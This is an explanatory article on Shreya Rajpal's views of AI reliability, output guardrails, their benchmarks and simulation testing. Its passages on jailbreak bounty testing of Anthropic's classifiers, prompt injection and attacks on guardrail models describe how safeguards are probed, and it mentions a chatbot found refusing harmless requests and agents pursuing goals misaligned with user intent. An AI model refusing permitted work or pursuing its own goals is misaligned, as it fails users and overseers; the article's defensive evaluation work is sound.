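# Shreya Rajpal's public views on AI reliability and guardrails

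## Why does Shreya Rajpal treat AI risk as a reliability problem?

Shreya Rajpal is a machine-learning engineer who created Guardrails, an open-source package for checking the output of AI models, and led the company Guardrails AI until the legal AI company Harvey bought it in September 2026. After studying at IIT Delhi and earning a master's degree in AI at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, Rajpal worked on self-driving cars at the start-up Drive.ai. According to Stanford Law School's biography, *Shreya Rajpal*, the work involved building computer vision models for perception, the part of the system that identifies what is around the car. Rajpal then joined a machine-learning team in Apple's Special Projects Group and later became a founding engineer at Predibase, a machine-learning infrastructure company. AI Engineer's conference profile, *Shreya Rajpal*, dates the Guardrails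 package to March 2023 and says that working on autonomous vehicles shaped Rajpal's view that consequential AI systems need explicit verification.

The package grew out of Rajpal's frustration with some applications she built at the end of 2022. In May 2023, she said in the Latent Space podcast episode *Guaranteed quality and structure in LLM outputs* that they worked well much of the time and failed the rest. She could control them only by rewriting the instructions, using capitals and exclamation marks if necessary.

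Several terms recur in Rajpal's public statements. A large language model (LLM) is a model trained on text that produces an answer to a written prompt. LLMs are nondeterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. A hallucination is content that a model makes up and presents as fact. Rajpal uses "guardrail" to mean one explicit check on a model's input or output. The code for that check is a validator, and a guard is a set of guardrails wrapped around a model call. When an answer fails a check, the guard can send it back to the model with the reason and ask for a new one, which Rajpal calls re-asking.

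### From a database query to a chain of errors

In her conference talk *Trust, but Verify*, Rajpal (2023) began with ordinary software. When a program queries a database for how much one user spent last month, the database may be unreachable, but any figure it returns will match the stored records. Engineers can therefore build one component on top of another without wondering what the lower one will return.

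A call to an LLM comes with no such contract. The same question may get different answers, and the next component has to work with whichever one it receives. If that component's output feeds another decision, the errors compound. Rajpal gave no figures, but for illustration, suppose a task has ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time and fail independently. The chance that all ten succeed is about 60%. At 99% per step, it is about 90%. Real failures tend to cluster on hard inputs, so the true success rate may be somewhat higher than independence implies.

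That calculation depends only on the error rate. A component that always gives the same answer to the same input, but is wrong on 5% of inputs, makes the chain as unreliable as one that is wrong equally often but gives varying answers. Rajpal's talk presented nondeterminism as the root cause of unreliable applications, which conflates repeatability with correctness, properties that later research has distinguished.

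People can work around many of an LLM's mistakes. A programmer ignores a bad suggestion from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and a ChatGPT user explains the mistake and asks again. Rajpal was concerned about applications where correctness is critical and no person checks the output. In 2023, these were also the applications where companies used LLMs least.

What counts as correct depends on the job. In *Building the Next Generation of Reliable AI*, a February keynote, Rajpal (2024) observed that the same system can write a database query, an article about data software or a poem about the San Francisco 49ers losing the Super Bowl. A company that uses it for customer support wants it to explain why somebody cannot log in, not to do any of those other things. On this definition, reliable AI is a general system kept to the one job an organisation wants done. Even profanity is not always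 a fault. Rajpal reported more than ten conversations with organisations that wanted models able to swear, because their product needed to sound authentic.

Once a developer has written down what an acceptable answer looks like, the risk of a bad answer becomes an engineering problem, because a bad answer is then a defect, and engineers know how to detect, count and repair defects. Rajpal said reliable AI is related to "responsible AI" and AI governance, but the definition is narrower than either because it covers only whether the system serves the purposes of whoever deploys it.

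### The self-driving comparison

Rajpal's approach to unpredictable components comes from self-driving cars. On The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Keeping the AI Revolution on the Rails* in May 2023, Rajpal described a powerful deep-learning perception model that feeds a more rule-based decision system. The engineering problem is connecting the two so that the car behaves sensibly even when perception performs badly. Rajpal told Latent Space that Drive.ai did not use a single learned system to get from sensor data to steering. The learned parts were smaller pieces of a larger design, with guarantees at the boundaries between them. Extra sensors also helped, because a camera and a laser scanner covering the same street can each expose the other's mistakes.

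In an LLM application, the language model takes the place of the perception model, the rest of the application takes the place of the decision system, and the guardrails sit between them. Developers may then tolerate randomness inside the model as long as whatever passes between the model and the rest of the application meets stated conditions.

The comparison works best when whatever crosses the boundary can be checked. One of Rajpal's first test cases was a credit card agreement from which the model had to extract an interest rate, which must be a number within a plausible range. Free text is harder to check, and Rajpal conceded on The Cognitive Revolution that a requirement such as "must be funny" is next to impossible to validate. The comparison is weaker still for agents, LLM systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps. An agent sets some of its own intermediate goals, so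 the developer cannot specify in advance what a correct result for each would be. Rajpal called this a hard problem in 2023 and did not claim to have solved it. The car analogy was still in use in 2025, when the notes to Neural Compass' *How Do We Put Guardrails on AI?* listed the lessons of self-driving for LLM reliability among the topics of the conversation.

### The 2023 forecast

An obvious objection is that models improve, so a company selling checks is selling a fix for a temporary problem. The Latent Space hosts asked Rajpal what would stay the same as models got better. Rajpal answered that longer context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) would certainly arrive, and that models would also become faster and more memory-efficient, which together would make them cheaper to run.

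Three problems would remain. Models would still give different answers to the same input, even at temperature zero, where a model always chooses the most probable next word or word fragment. Providers would keep updating models without notice, and Rajpal had already seen one such update break a carefully tuned prompt. There would also always be unusual inputs, known as the long tail, that neither tests nor training data cover. In Rajpal's view, more data and larger models would not solve this last problem, so developers would need to combine LLMs with rules and with older, smaller machine-learning models.

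Rajpal said she chose the problem because of these constants, and she had already left a job to work on it full time, so her forecast was also a business case.

### How the forecast has fared

The easy half came true quickly, as context windows grew and prices fell. The software developer Simon Willison recorded in *OpenAI structured outputs* that input to OpenAI's August 2024 model cost half as much as input to the version released that May.

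Model providers have taken over most of the work of enforcing format. In 2023 Rajpal called guaranteed structure the "core proposition" of Guardrails and among its most popular features. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* announced a feature that holds a model's output to a schema, a formal description of the fields and types the developer expects. On OpenAI's own tests with complex schemas, the new model matched the format 100% of the time, against less than 40% for a GPT-4 version from June 2023. Willison noted limits at launch: the feature supported only part of the schema language, and a refusal on safety grounds came back as a separate message. Still, developers who only wanted well-formed data no longer needed an outside package. Rajpal had half expected this, and said in 2023 that OpenAI probably already ran internal guardrails. The method also fits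 her argument fairly well, because OpenAI reached the perfect score by adding an explicit constraint to a trained model. However, the constraint doesn't ensure that the values are correct, so a correctly formatted field can still contain the wrong interest rate.

Rajpal had called machine learning "fundamentally non-deterministic" and, in the 2023 talk, cited as evidence five runs of an unchanged experiment at temperature zero that gave different benchmark scores. (Rajpal did not name the model or say how far the scores differed.) Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, traced the cause to how servers group requests. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of a long sum can change its result. For example, a computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together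 in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which the chip adds. When two candidate words are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

The lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). They first differed at the next token, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The lab then switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process 1,000 requests in a separate test on a smaller model.

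So the word "fundamentally" was wrong. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) also calls exact repeatability a tractable engineering problem. Rajpal also pointed towards the wrong cause by remarking that temperature zero is not the same as a fixed random seed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the randomness of sampling, while these differences come from arithmetic and the way servers group requests.

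The forecast has held up better as a description of what developers would encounter in practice. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reported building the fix into SGLang, a widely used program for running models, within weeks. Yet *BlockLock* (November 2026) finds that current serving systems do not provide reproducibility in practice and that every existing remedy has a drawback. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that, besides batch size, the number and version of the chips can change answers. A developer who rents a model from a provider can't control the batch size, the chips or the serving software.

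### Why a repeatable answer can still be wrong

The two answers about Feynman's birthplace, Queens and New York City, differ but are both correct, since Queens is part of New York City. Consistent answers can also be wrong. Rajpal's 2023 talk included a help-desk chatbot that invents the place where a customer can change a password. If it ran on perfectly deterministic software, it would send every customer who typed the same question to the same nonexistent menu. Engineers trust a database because its answers match the records, rather than because it gives the same answer each time.

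Repeatability is useful mostly in testing. *LLM-42* (2026) argues that evaluations, safety audits and regression tests (checks that an update has not broken something) need it, while many everyday workloads do not. But testing one wording of a question does not show how the system will respond when a customer phrases it differently. This is Rajpal's third problem, the long tail. It is the only one of the three that deterministic software does not address, and the argument depends mostly on it.

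In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured reliability separately from capability in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on 165 research-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted each task five times, and again with reworded instructions and with deliberately broken tools. The score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, as does one that fails all five, while three successes in five give 0.04. The score therefore separates consistency from success, which Rajpal's database comparison treated together.

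Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it every time. Many models handled broken tools well but had trouble with paraphrased prompts, which is close to what Rajpal had predicted about oddly worded prompts. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The models' stated confidence did come closer to their real success rate, and the newest models broke fewer rules.

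This supports Rajpal's forecast but doesn't prove it. Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks with one agent design for each, and a two-year trend cannot show that scaling will never be enough. Rising accuracy also weakens the compounding argument in practice. If the error rate per step falls from 5% to 0.5%, the ten-step task succeeds about 95% of the time. But such averages don't measure how severe the failures are. Most failures of AI agents are benign and a few are catastrophic, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out, so a system can fail rarely and still be unfit for use.

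### What the reliability framing covers poorly

Deliberate misuse fits the definition poorly. If reliable AI means a system held to its deployer's objective, a tool that writes convincing fraud letters for a fraudster is reliable. Outside attacks fit somewhat better. Rajpal told The Cognitive Revolution that machine learning alone would not solve prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads, and that developers should check both inputs and outputs. But attackers, unlike customers with odd requests, look for failures on purpose, and a failure that occurs once in ten thousand ordinary conversations is a small problem only until someone looks for it. Rabanser and colleagues exclude adversarial attacks from their measurements.

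People who neither build nor use the system have no say in what its developer counts as correct. Asked in 2023 for the biggest concern about AI, Rajpal named job displacement, which illustrates this gap. Better guardrails would not prevent job displacement and might well speed it up, since a company can hand over more work to a system it trusts.

A model could also have aims that differ from its developer's. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated "while still pursuing goals misaligned with user intent". They treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for safe deployment.

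The best reply on Rajpal's behalf is that a check outside the model does not depend on why the model went wrong. A rule that stops an AI system from deleting database tables works whether the command came from a hallucination, an attacker or the model's own aims. Unreliability was also the most frequent concern in an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, which Rabanser and colleagues cite. The reply works well for harms that somebody has thought to specify and that show up in a single output or action. It is much weaker for harms that build up over many acceptable-looking steps, and it fails when the person writing the rules intends the harm.

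## How are checks outside the model meant to work, and why not rely on the model?

An LLM application usually sends a prompt to a model and uses whatever comes back. In the 2023 talk *Trust, but Verify*, Rajpal proposed putting a "verification suite" between the model and the application, a set of independent checks that an output must pass before the application uses it. Developers choose the checks that suit their product. A healthcare chatbot might need a check for patients' personal data, a code generator needs one that confirms the code runs, and a McDonald's chatbot should have one that stops it from calling Burger King's burger the best in town.

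Guardrails adds each requirement to the prompt as an instruction, which makes a good answer more likely, and then checks the answer against the same requirement. Rajpal considers the check necessary because a model may ignore an instruction. In the 2024 keynote, Rajpal mentioned a collaborator whose prompt warned that somebody would die if the output had the wrong format, but even that didn't guarantee the correct format.

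In a 2023 talk, Rajpal summed up the idea by quoting Alex Graveley, the creator of GitHub Copilot, who wrote, "Add a constraint checker to check for valid generation." If a rule was broken, Graveley suggested what Rajpal calls re-asking. Rajpal noted that Graveley's post was recent and that Guardrails had worked this way since the start of the year.

### What happens when a check fails

Re-asking is one of six responses Rajpal listed. The program can also filter out the offending part, fix it with ordinary code, fall back on another system, refrain from answering, or simply log the failure.

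Guardrails AI's documentation page *OnFail Actions* applies most of these to the output "damn you!" Re-asking sends the model an error message that names the forbidden words. Fixing deletes "damn" and returns "you!", which obeys the rule but is useless. Filtering and refraining both return nothing. Logging returns "damn you!" unchanged, so a developer can monitor failures but doesn't block them. Fixing works better for personal data. In Guardrails AI's *Use on fail actions*, the program replaces a name and an email address with placeholders and leaves the rest of the sentence intact.

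The current list of built-in responses in Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* no longer includes falling back on another system. It does include raising an exception, which stops the normal flow and lets the developer's own code handle the failure, for example by calling another system. The company now recommends exceptions over re-asking and fixing for complex applications. Exceptions and logging are also the only listed responses that work with streaming, where users see the text as the model generates it, so a program can't re-ask for what they have already read.

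### The invented password setting

Rajpal's main example was a help-desk chatbot that invents where a customer can change a password. It is supposed to answer from the organisation's help-centre articles without inventing content, using foul language or mentioning competitors. The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application finds relevant passages in trusted documents and adds them to the prompt.

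In what Rajpal called a toy example, a model has the relevant passages but gives an answer naming a location that appears in none of them. The answer fails a "provenance" guardrail, which requires the source to support every statement. Guardrails then generates a new prompt that points out the unsupported part, supplies the passages again and asks for a correction. The second answer passes and goes to the customer.

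Rajpal said the provenance guardrail drew on several techniques. Embedding similarity converts texts into lists of numbers and measures how close they are, which helps find the passage an answer came from. It is weak evidence by itself, because "go to Security settings" and "go to Profile settings" are similar sentences that give different instructions. Natural language inference uses a classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another. The last technique asks an LLM whether the passages support the answer. All of these check whether the answer matches the source, not whether it is true. If the organisation has moved the password setting without updating the article, the guardrail will approve the old location and may reject the new one.

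Re-asking mostly reduces the number of customers who get no answer. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time, and a check catches 80% of the wrong answers and never rejects a right one. Without re-asking, 90% of customers get a right answer, 2% get a wrong one and 8% get none. If the second attempt is as good as the first, one re-ask changes those figures to about 97.2%, 2.2% and 0.6%. Further re-asks leave the share of wrong answers at about 2.2%, because that share depends on what the check misses.

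A model that is told what it got wrong may do better on the next attempt, and Rajpal said that re-asked outputs tend to be more correct. It may also rephrase the mistake in a way that the check doesn't catch. Each attempt takes time and costs money, so developers limit the number of re-asks.

### Choosing a checker, from cheap to expensive

Rajpal recommended testing a model's output in an external system where possible. Her usual example was a model that turns questions into SQL, the language for querying databases. She told Latent Space that Guardrails builds a sandbox, an isolated test database, from the developer's schema when the application starts. It runs each generated query there and sends any error back to the model. Ordinary code can fix some errors without another model call, such as by replacing the name of a nonexistent table with the closest existing name. Rajpal said that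 the sandbox and re-asking together substantially improved the queries, but gave no figures. A query can still run without errors and answer a different question from the one the user asked.

Simple rules suit outputs with a predictable form, such as a phone number or a contract's interest rate, which should include a percentage sign. For toxicity or harmful advice, Rajpal preferred small classifiers because an LLM is more powerful than the task requires. In *The LLM Guardrails Index*, presented at a March 2025 conference, Rajpal (2025) said that most guardrails are small fine-tuned models of this kind. She reserved a second LLM for vaguer questions, such as whether a reply has the right tone or stays coherent over several sentences.

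Most guardrails combine these methods in what Rajpal called a waterfall. The program tries the fast, cheap methods first and moves on to slower ones only if the result is uncertain. LLM-based checks come last because they are by far the slowest. Another reason to avoid them is that sending text containing personal data to an outside LLM would itself disclose the data.

Engineers used this ordering long before LLMs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to a 2001 object-detection system by Viola and Jones, in which a first layer that needed little computation discarded most candidates and left the heavier computation for ambiguous ones. If the first check wrongly clears an output, later checks never run on it, so the first stage should flag too much rather than too little.

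### The 2024 ratings

In the February 2024 keynote, Rajpal compared guardrails with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), LLM self-evaluation (asking a model to judge its own output) and fine-tuning (training a model further for the task). She used customizability to mean how well a method fits a particular use case, and controllability to mean how far it gives guarantees rather than suggestions. The table summarizes her spoken remarks.

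| | RAG | LLM self-evaluation | Fine-tuning | Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Not great | Wanting | Fantastic | Great |
| Cost | Okay | Poor | Weak | Great |
| Latency | Great | Poor | Not stated | Wanting |
| Customizability | Great | Not stated | Not great | Wanting |
| Controllability | Not great | Poor | Weak | Great |
| Ease of use | Awesome | Great | Weak | Biggest challenge |

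Rajpal called RAG "prompting on steroids", because the model can still ignore the passages it receives. Self-evaluation uses one untrusted judgement to check another. Fine-tuning works, but it needs a dataset and expensive training, and an organisation has to repeat much of the work for each new requirement.

She also told the audience that she was "obviously biased", since her company was named after one of the four methods, guardrails, and conceded that the method had weaknesses. Guardrails always require extra computation after the model has answered. They were also hard to use, because a developer had to build a check for every risk.

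The ratings were not based on measurements. The weaknesses Rajpal conceded were also convenient, because in the same talk she launched Guardrails Hub, which addressed all of them with a library of more than 50 ready-made, configurable validators and support for streaming. The four methods are also not really rivals. RAG supplies the text that a provenance guardrail needs, and a guardrail that relies on an LLM has much the same problems as self-evaluation. Rajpal wanted developers to combine the methods.

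### One guardrail per concern

Meta's Llama Guard uses one general model to screen for many kinds of harm. Asked about this in 2025, Rajpal argued instead for a separate guardrail for each concern, because organisations disagree about what counts as a fault. Invented content is a liability in customer support but useful in songwriting. Advice on splitting up savings is helpful in a small company's app, but regulation makes it risky for a bank. Some of the financial institutions Rajpal worked with wanted a chatbot that would discuss their three products and refuse to give even a neutral answer about an election. Other organisations want fewer restrictions than models come with, and some have asked for models that can swear.

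Rajpal allowed that a company might apply the same checks for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), personal data and unsafe content in all its applications, and add others for each one.

Separate guardrails are easier to adjust, measure and replace, but their mistakes add up. If ten guardrails each independently reject 1% of good answers, together they reject nearly 10%. Running them in parallel saves time but doesn't lower that rate.

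Her argument also conflates who writes the rules with how many models apply them. Customers' varied needs show that they should write their own rules, but not that each rule needs its own model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced a checking model that applies whatever policy the developer gives it, so one model can serve both a bank and a songwriting app. Specialised checkers may still be preferable in some cases. TechInformed reported OpenAI's caveats that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can do better on some complex risks, and that the general model may be too slow or costly to run on everything.

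### Did the large laboratories adopt the same design?

Rajpal claimed in the same 2025 session that large AI laboratories were starting to agree with her company's approach. She cited Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and an OpenAI release from the day before.

Anthropic built its classifiers to stop people from using its Claude models to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals. They used an LLM to generate training examples from the list, then fine-tuned two other LLMs on those examples. One screens what the user writes, and the other screens the answer as it appears and can stop it partway.

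The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly every question in a domain. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got all ten forbidden questions answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The prototype also refused many harmless requests. A later version blocked over 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to computing costs. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from January 2026, reports that a bug-bounty programme found one universal jailbreak in the first generation.

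This example supports part of Rajpal's claim, because the classifiers sit outside the model, enforce explicit rules and deal with one narrow concern. But Anthropic wrote the rules and applied them to its customers, whereas Rajpal wanted separate guardrails so that each customer could choose. A bank and a songwriting app also don't need different rules about help with nerve agents.

The second generation moved further from her design. An answer that looks harmless by itself can be harmful when read with the question, so Anthropic replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads both. This cut successful attacks by more than half but required 50% more computation. To offset that increase, Anthropic added a probe, a very small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally as it generates text. The probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to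 a stronger check. The whole system adds about 1% to the computation required and refused 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of use. *AI safety at the frontier* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind arrived at a similar design, although its version monitors only inputs.

Rajpal recommended starting with the cheap check. However, a probe needs access to the model's internals, which neither a company renting a model from a provider nor a seller of external checks has.

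OpenAI's release is better evidence for her claim. She probably meant the toolkit described in OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (11 March 2025). It included "guardrails" that developers configure to check inputs and outputs, which resemble Rajpal's design in both name and function.

### Does safety belong in the model or outside it?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who were not selling guardrails, argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that defences against misuse must lie mainly outside the model. They point out that a phishing email is usually an ordinary email with a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which is not shown to the model that writes the email. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

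That conclusion resembles Rajpal's, but the defences they have in mind are email scanners and blocklists of malicious sites, which operate at the recipient's end. A guardrail on the model checks the same innocent-looking email that the model wrote, usually with no more information about the link. They also think it is easier to detect misuse afterwards, from the hundreds of queries an account has made, than to judge each query as it arrives. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they say its argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection, which are closer to Rajpal's concerns. It therefore supports her scepticism about relying on the model more than her case for guardrails.

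Narayanan and Kapoor see some value in training, and they want models to refuse some content, such as child sexual abuse material, in any context. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

Rajpal gave fine-tuning her highest rating for efficacy, which is part of the case for training. A guardrail can reject a bad answer, but the model still has to produce a good one. If the model fails often, a strict guardrail causes many retries and refusals, whereas training can make good answers more common. Training may also carry over to situations nobody wrote a rule for, though not reliably. Its effects remain when somebody downloads the weights and runs them without the developer's guardrails, although that person can train the safety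 behaviour away with some work.

In Anthropic's test, training alone stopped only 14% of the attacks. *Position* (2026) argues for combining three layers of control: selecting the training data, altering the model through training or changes to its internals, and placing guardrails on its inputs, outputs and actions. Each layer fails in its own ways when used alone. The companies that build models can work on all three, but a bank that rents a model has little or no say over the first two, so Rajpal's advice suits her customers better than it suits those companies.

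## How well do the checks work, and why did Rajpal turn to simulation?

In 2023, Rajpal often described guardrails in terms of guarantees. She told Latent Space that the package offered "semantic guarantees", for example that a summary would be faithful to its source documents. For agents, she wanted more than "models checking each other".

By 2024 Rajpal was saying that many guardrails are themselves machine-learning models. A sandbox that runs a database query can guarantee only that the query runs, but a classifier that looks for unfaithful summaries has an error rate, so it can't guarantee anything about a particular summary. Rajpal had objected to LLM self-evaluation by asking "who will guard the guards", and the same question applies to these classifiers. Her answer, at the end of the March 2025 talk, was to urge developers to "benchmark every single ML model" they use.

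### What an imperfect check does to 1,000 answers

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them are wrong. A checker catches 80% of the wrong answers but also flags 5% of the right ones. It therefore flags 80 wrong answers and 45 right ones, and misses 20 wrong answers.

Recall is the share of real faults that a checker flags, here 80%. Precision is the share of its flags that are real faults, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. F1 combines the two into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). This checker's F1 is 0.71. A checker needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1.

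Suppose the chatbot asks the model once more whenever an answer is flagged, and the model and the checker keep the same error rates. The 125 extra calls produce 12 or 13 wrong answers, and the checker misses two or three of them. In total, about 22 wrong answers reach customers. About 16 other customers get a refusal, including about six whose second answer was right. Flagged questions tend to be hard, so in practice the second answers may be wrong more often.

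Precision and F1 also depend on how often the model's answers are wrong. The table shows the same illustrative checker on three sets of answers.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 94% | 0.86 |
| 10% | 80% | 64% | 0.71 |
| 1% | 80% | 14% | 0.24 |

A benchmark with as many bad examples as good ones therefore overstates the precision a company will see if most of its chatbot's answers are right. As models improve, a larger share of an unchanged checker's flags will be false alarms. This is a problem for Rajpal's 2023 forecast, because a checker may need to improve along with the model to remain worth running.

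### The Guardrails Index

Rajpal complained that people discussed guardrails without saying how accurate or fast they were. In response, her company, Guardrails AI, launched the Guardrails Index in February 2025. According to *Introducing the AI Guardrails Index* (2025), the company compared more than 20 guardrails on six tasks: detecting jailbreaks, personal data, harmful content, hallucinations, mentions of competitors and restricted topics. Rajpal said these were the most popular uses on Guardrails Hub. The team used public data sets where it found good ones, rebalanced others, and built new ones where nothing public existed.

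The results for detecting personally identifiable information (PII), such as names and phone numbers, surprised Rajpal. Many developers mask PII with Microsoft's Presidio, which relies mostly on rules and older language-processing techniques. OpenAI's *Contains PII* documents a guardrail that also uses Presidio, with additions such as a search for encoded data. Rajpal praised Presidio as fast, cheap and easy to use, but said nobody really measured how well it worked. Presidio scored an F1 of 0.37 on a public data set from the organisation AI4Privacy and took about 15 milliseconds. She reported her company's guardrail scored 75% higher and took about 64 milliseconds, a delay she said people would hardly notice.

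The company's written figures are close to these. Rajpal (2024), in *New State-of-the-Art Guardrails*, gave F1 scores of 0.652 and 0.370, the first 76% higher, and a time of 70 milliseconds for the company's guardrail on a graphics processor. The post also reported, as her talk did not, that the guardrail took 653 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, about 40 times as long as Presidio. Users could well notice that delay, especially if the application checks both the question and the answer.

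Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* attributes Presidio's low F1 score of 0.3697 to a recall of 0.3905 "despite a good precision", but these figures are hard to reconcile with good precision. If both came from the same overall counts, precision would be only about 0.35, and nearly two-thirds of Presidio's flags would be wrong. The company may instead have averaged the scores for different types of PII, in which case they needn't fit the usual F1 formula. The difference matters to developers because a tool that misses personal data needs a different remedy from one that masks harmless words.

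Every system scored poorly on names. The open-source model GLiNER had the best F1, 0.45, and the company's guardrail scored 0.44. Rajpal also mentioned a score of about 0.1, apparently Presidio's. Scores for email addresses and phone numbers were mostly above 0.8. A simple pattern can describe a phone number, but "Rose" might be a patient, a flower or a colour. A hospital that chose a guardrail by its overall score could end up with one that masks phone numbers well but is poor at finding patients' names.

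Guardrails AI's *Guardrails PII* describes the winning PII guardrail as a combination of Presidio and GLiNER, two of the tools it was compared with, so its win over Presidio alone is unsurprising. The result is better evidence for Rajpal's advice to combine methods than for the superiority of her company's product. On names, the combination did no better than GLiNER.

Guardrails AI ranked its own guardrails first in all six categories, with scores from 0.65 for PII to 0.93 for restricted topics. In jailbreak detection, its F1 of 0.815 was barely ahead of the 0.810 for a prompted Anthropic model, which was much slower. For hallucinations, Guardrails AI gave its own checker 0.766 and MiniCheck, a rival from Bespoke Labs, 0.752. The data set listed only 693 errors, so a different sample could easily reverse that lead. The company's checker also took about six times as long as MiniCheck.

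To its credit, the company published its data sets so that others could repeat the tests. But it also chose the tasks, prepared the data and entered its own products, so it could have unintentionally favoured them in many ways.

### What outside evaluations found

Other organisations have since run their own comparisons. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* describes GuardBench as the first third-party ranking of guardrail models. IBM had a reason to publicise the ranking, since its models held six of the top ten places, but IBM didn't run it.

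*GuardSet-X* (2025) tested 19 guardrail models against safety policies from several fields. Many models' F1 scores varied widely between risk categories. Newer models covered more kinds of risk but sometimes did worse on common ones, and every model was vulnerable to attacks optimised against it. These results support Rajpal's advice to measure a guardrail on the specific concern it is meant to address.

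A single F1 score can also hide a large gap between a checker's precision and its recall. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla's AI company, Mozilla.ai, tested detectors on emails containing hidden instructions. One detector caught every attack, but its precision was 0.64, so more than a third of its flags were false alarms. NVIDIA's *Nemotron PII* reports 92% recall and an F1 of 64% for a PII model. Those figures imply a precision of about 49%, so roughly half of what the model flags isn't personal data. A hospital releasing records for research might accept that, but a support chatbot that kept blanking out product names would annoy its users.

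NVIDIA's F1 is almost the same as the 0.65 that Guardrails AI reported for its PII guardrail, but similar scores don't show that the two are equally good. Mozilla.ai's documentation, *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, treats scores as comparable only if the data set, labels, metric and threshold all match. The threshold is how confident a checker must be before it flags something, and lowering it usually raises recall but lowers precision.

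Some failures depend more on what information the checker has than on thresholds. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026), by Roya Pakzad and Daniel Nissani of Mozilla.ai, describes tests involving advice for refugees and asylum seekers. Native speakers had evaluated models' answers in 120 pairs of scenarios covering English, Farsi, Arabic, Sorani Kurdish and Pashto. The researchers then wrote guardrail policies in English and Farsi based on the recurring faults. Guardrails given only the text often approved claims they couldn't verify, such as whether an aid organisation existed or a law was still in force. They also gave different scores under identical policies in the two languages.

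Pakzad and Nissani then gave LLM judges access to tools such as web search, and 35 conference participants compared them with judges that had no tools. The two versions reached the same verdict 90% of the time, although agreement doesn't mean both were right. In one case, a judge with tools found a factual error that the judge without them missed. The benefit depended on the model, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 4.1 tool calls per run and GPT-5 Nano made only 0.2.

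### From checking answers to simulating users

A developer could use the Guardrails Index to choose a PII checker, but not to find out whether leaked personal data was the main risk in their product. Guardrails AI's *Reliable AI Though Simulation Testing Webinar* (2025) listed the questions the company's users asked most often: which guardrails they needed, how effective their guardrails were, and how to tell what was working.

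Agents made the first of these questions harder to answer because they set some of their own goals. In 2023, a Latent Space host asked whether a model could write its own guardrails. Rajpal hadn't tried it but saw no reason it shouldn't be possible. She noted that an agent's goals would then need automatically generated standards too.

Her company, Guardrails AI, responded in August 2025 with Snowglobe, a simulation testing product that runs an AI system against many synthetic users before real users meet it. The company's *Introducing Snowglobe* (2025) argued that most teams test an agent on 50 to 100 hand-picked examples, which cover only the cases where everything goes smoothly. Snowglobe instead creates synthetic users with different needs and manners, who hold thousands of conversations with the agent.

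Rajpal and Gupta (2026), in *Simulation-Maxxing*, explained how this works at Nubank, a Latin American digital bank where Aman Gupta is a principal machine-learning engineer. In their example, the simulated customer is Maria Souza, a 34-year-old designer who wants her first credit card and writes in curt, one-line messages. Nubank's real agent talks to her, but the simulator replaces the bank's systems with "mocked" tools that return invented data. Maria's address and account details have to stay the same throughout. If they changed, an agent could rightly refuse to verify her identity and still appear to have failed. After the conversation, LLM judges score the agent's behaviour turn by turn.

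Simulation partly avoids the problem of unstated goals. A person reading a finished conversation can often see that it went wrong without having written a rule for that failure, and can judge whether Maria got her card without judging every intermediate step. Summify's *Snowglobe*, an automated summary of Rajpal's later Latent Space interview *Snowglobe: Simulations for your AI*, mentions a chatbot that turned out to refuse harmless requests, a problem its developers hadn't been looking for. A guardrail against toxic language would not have caught it.

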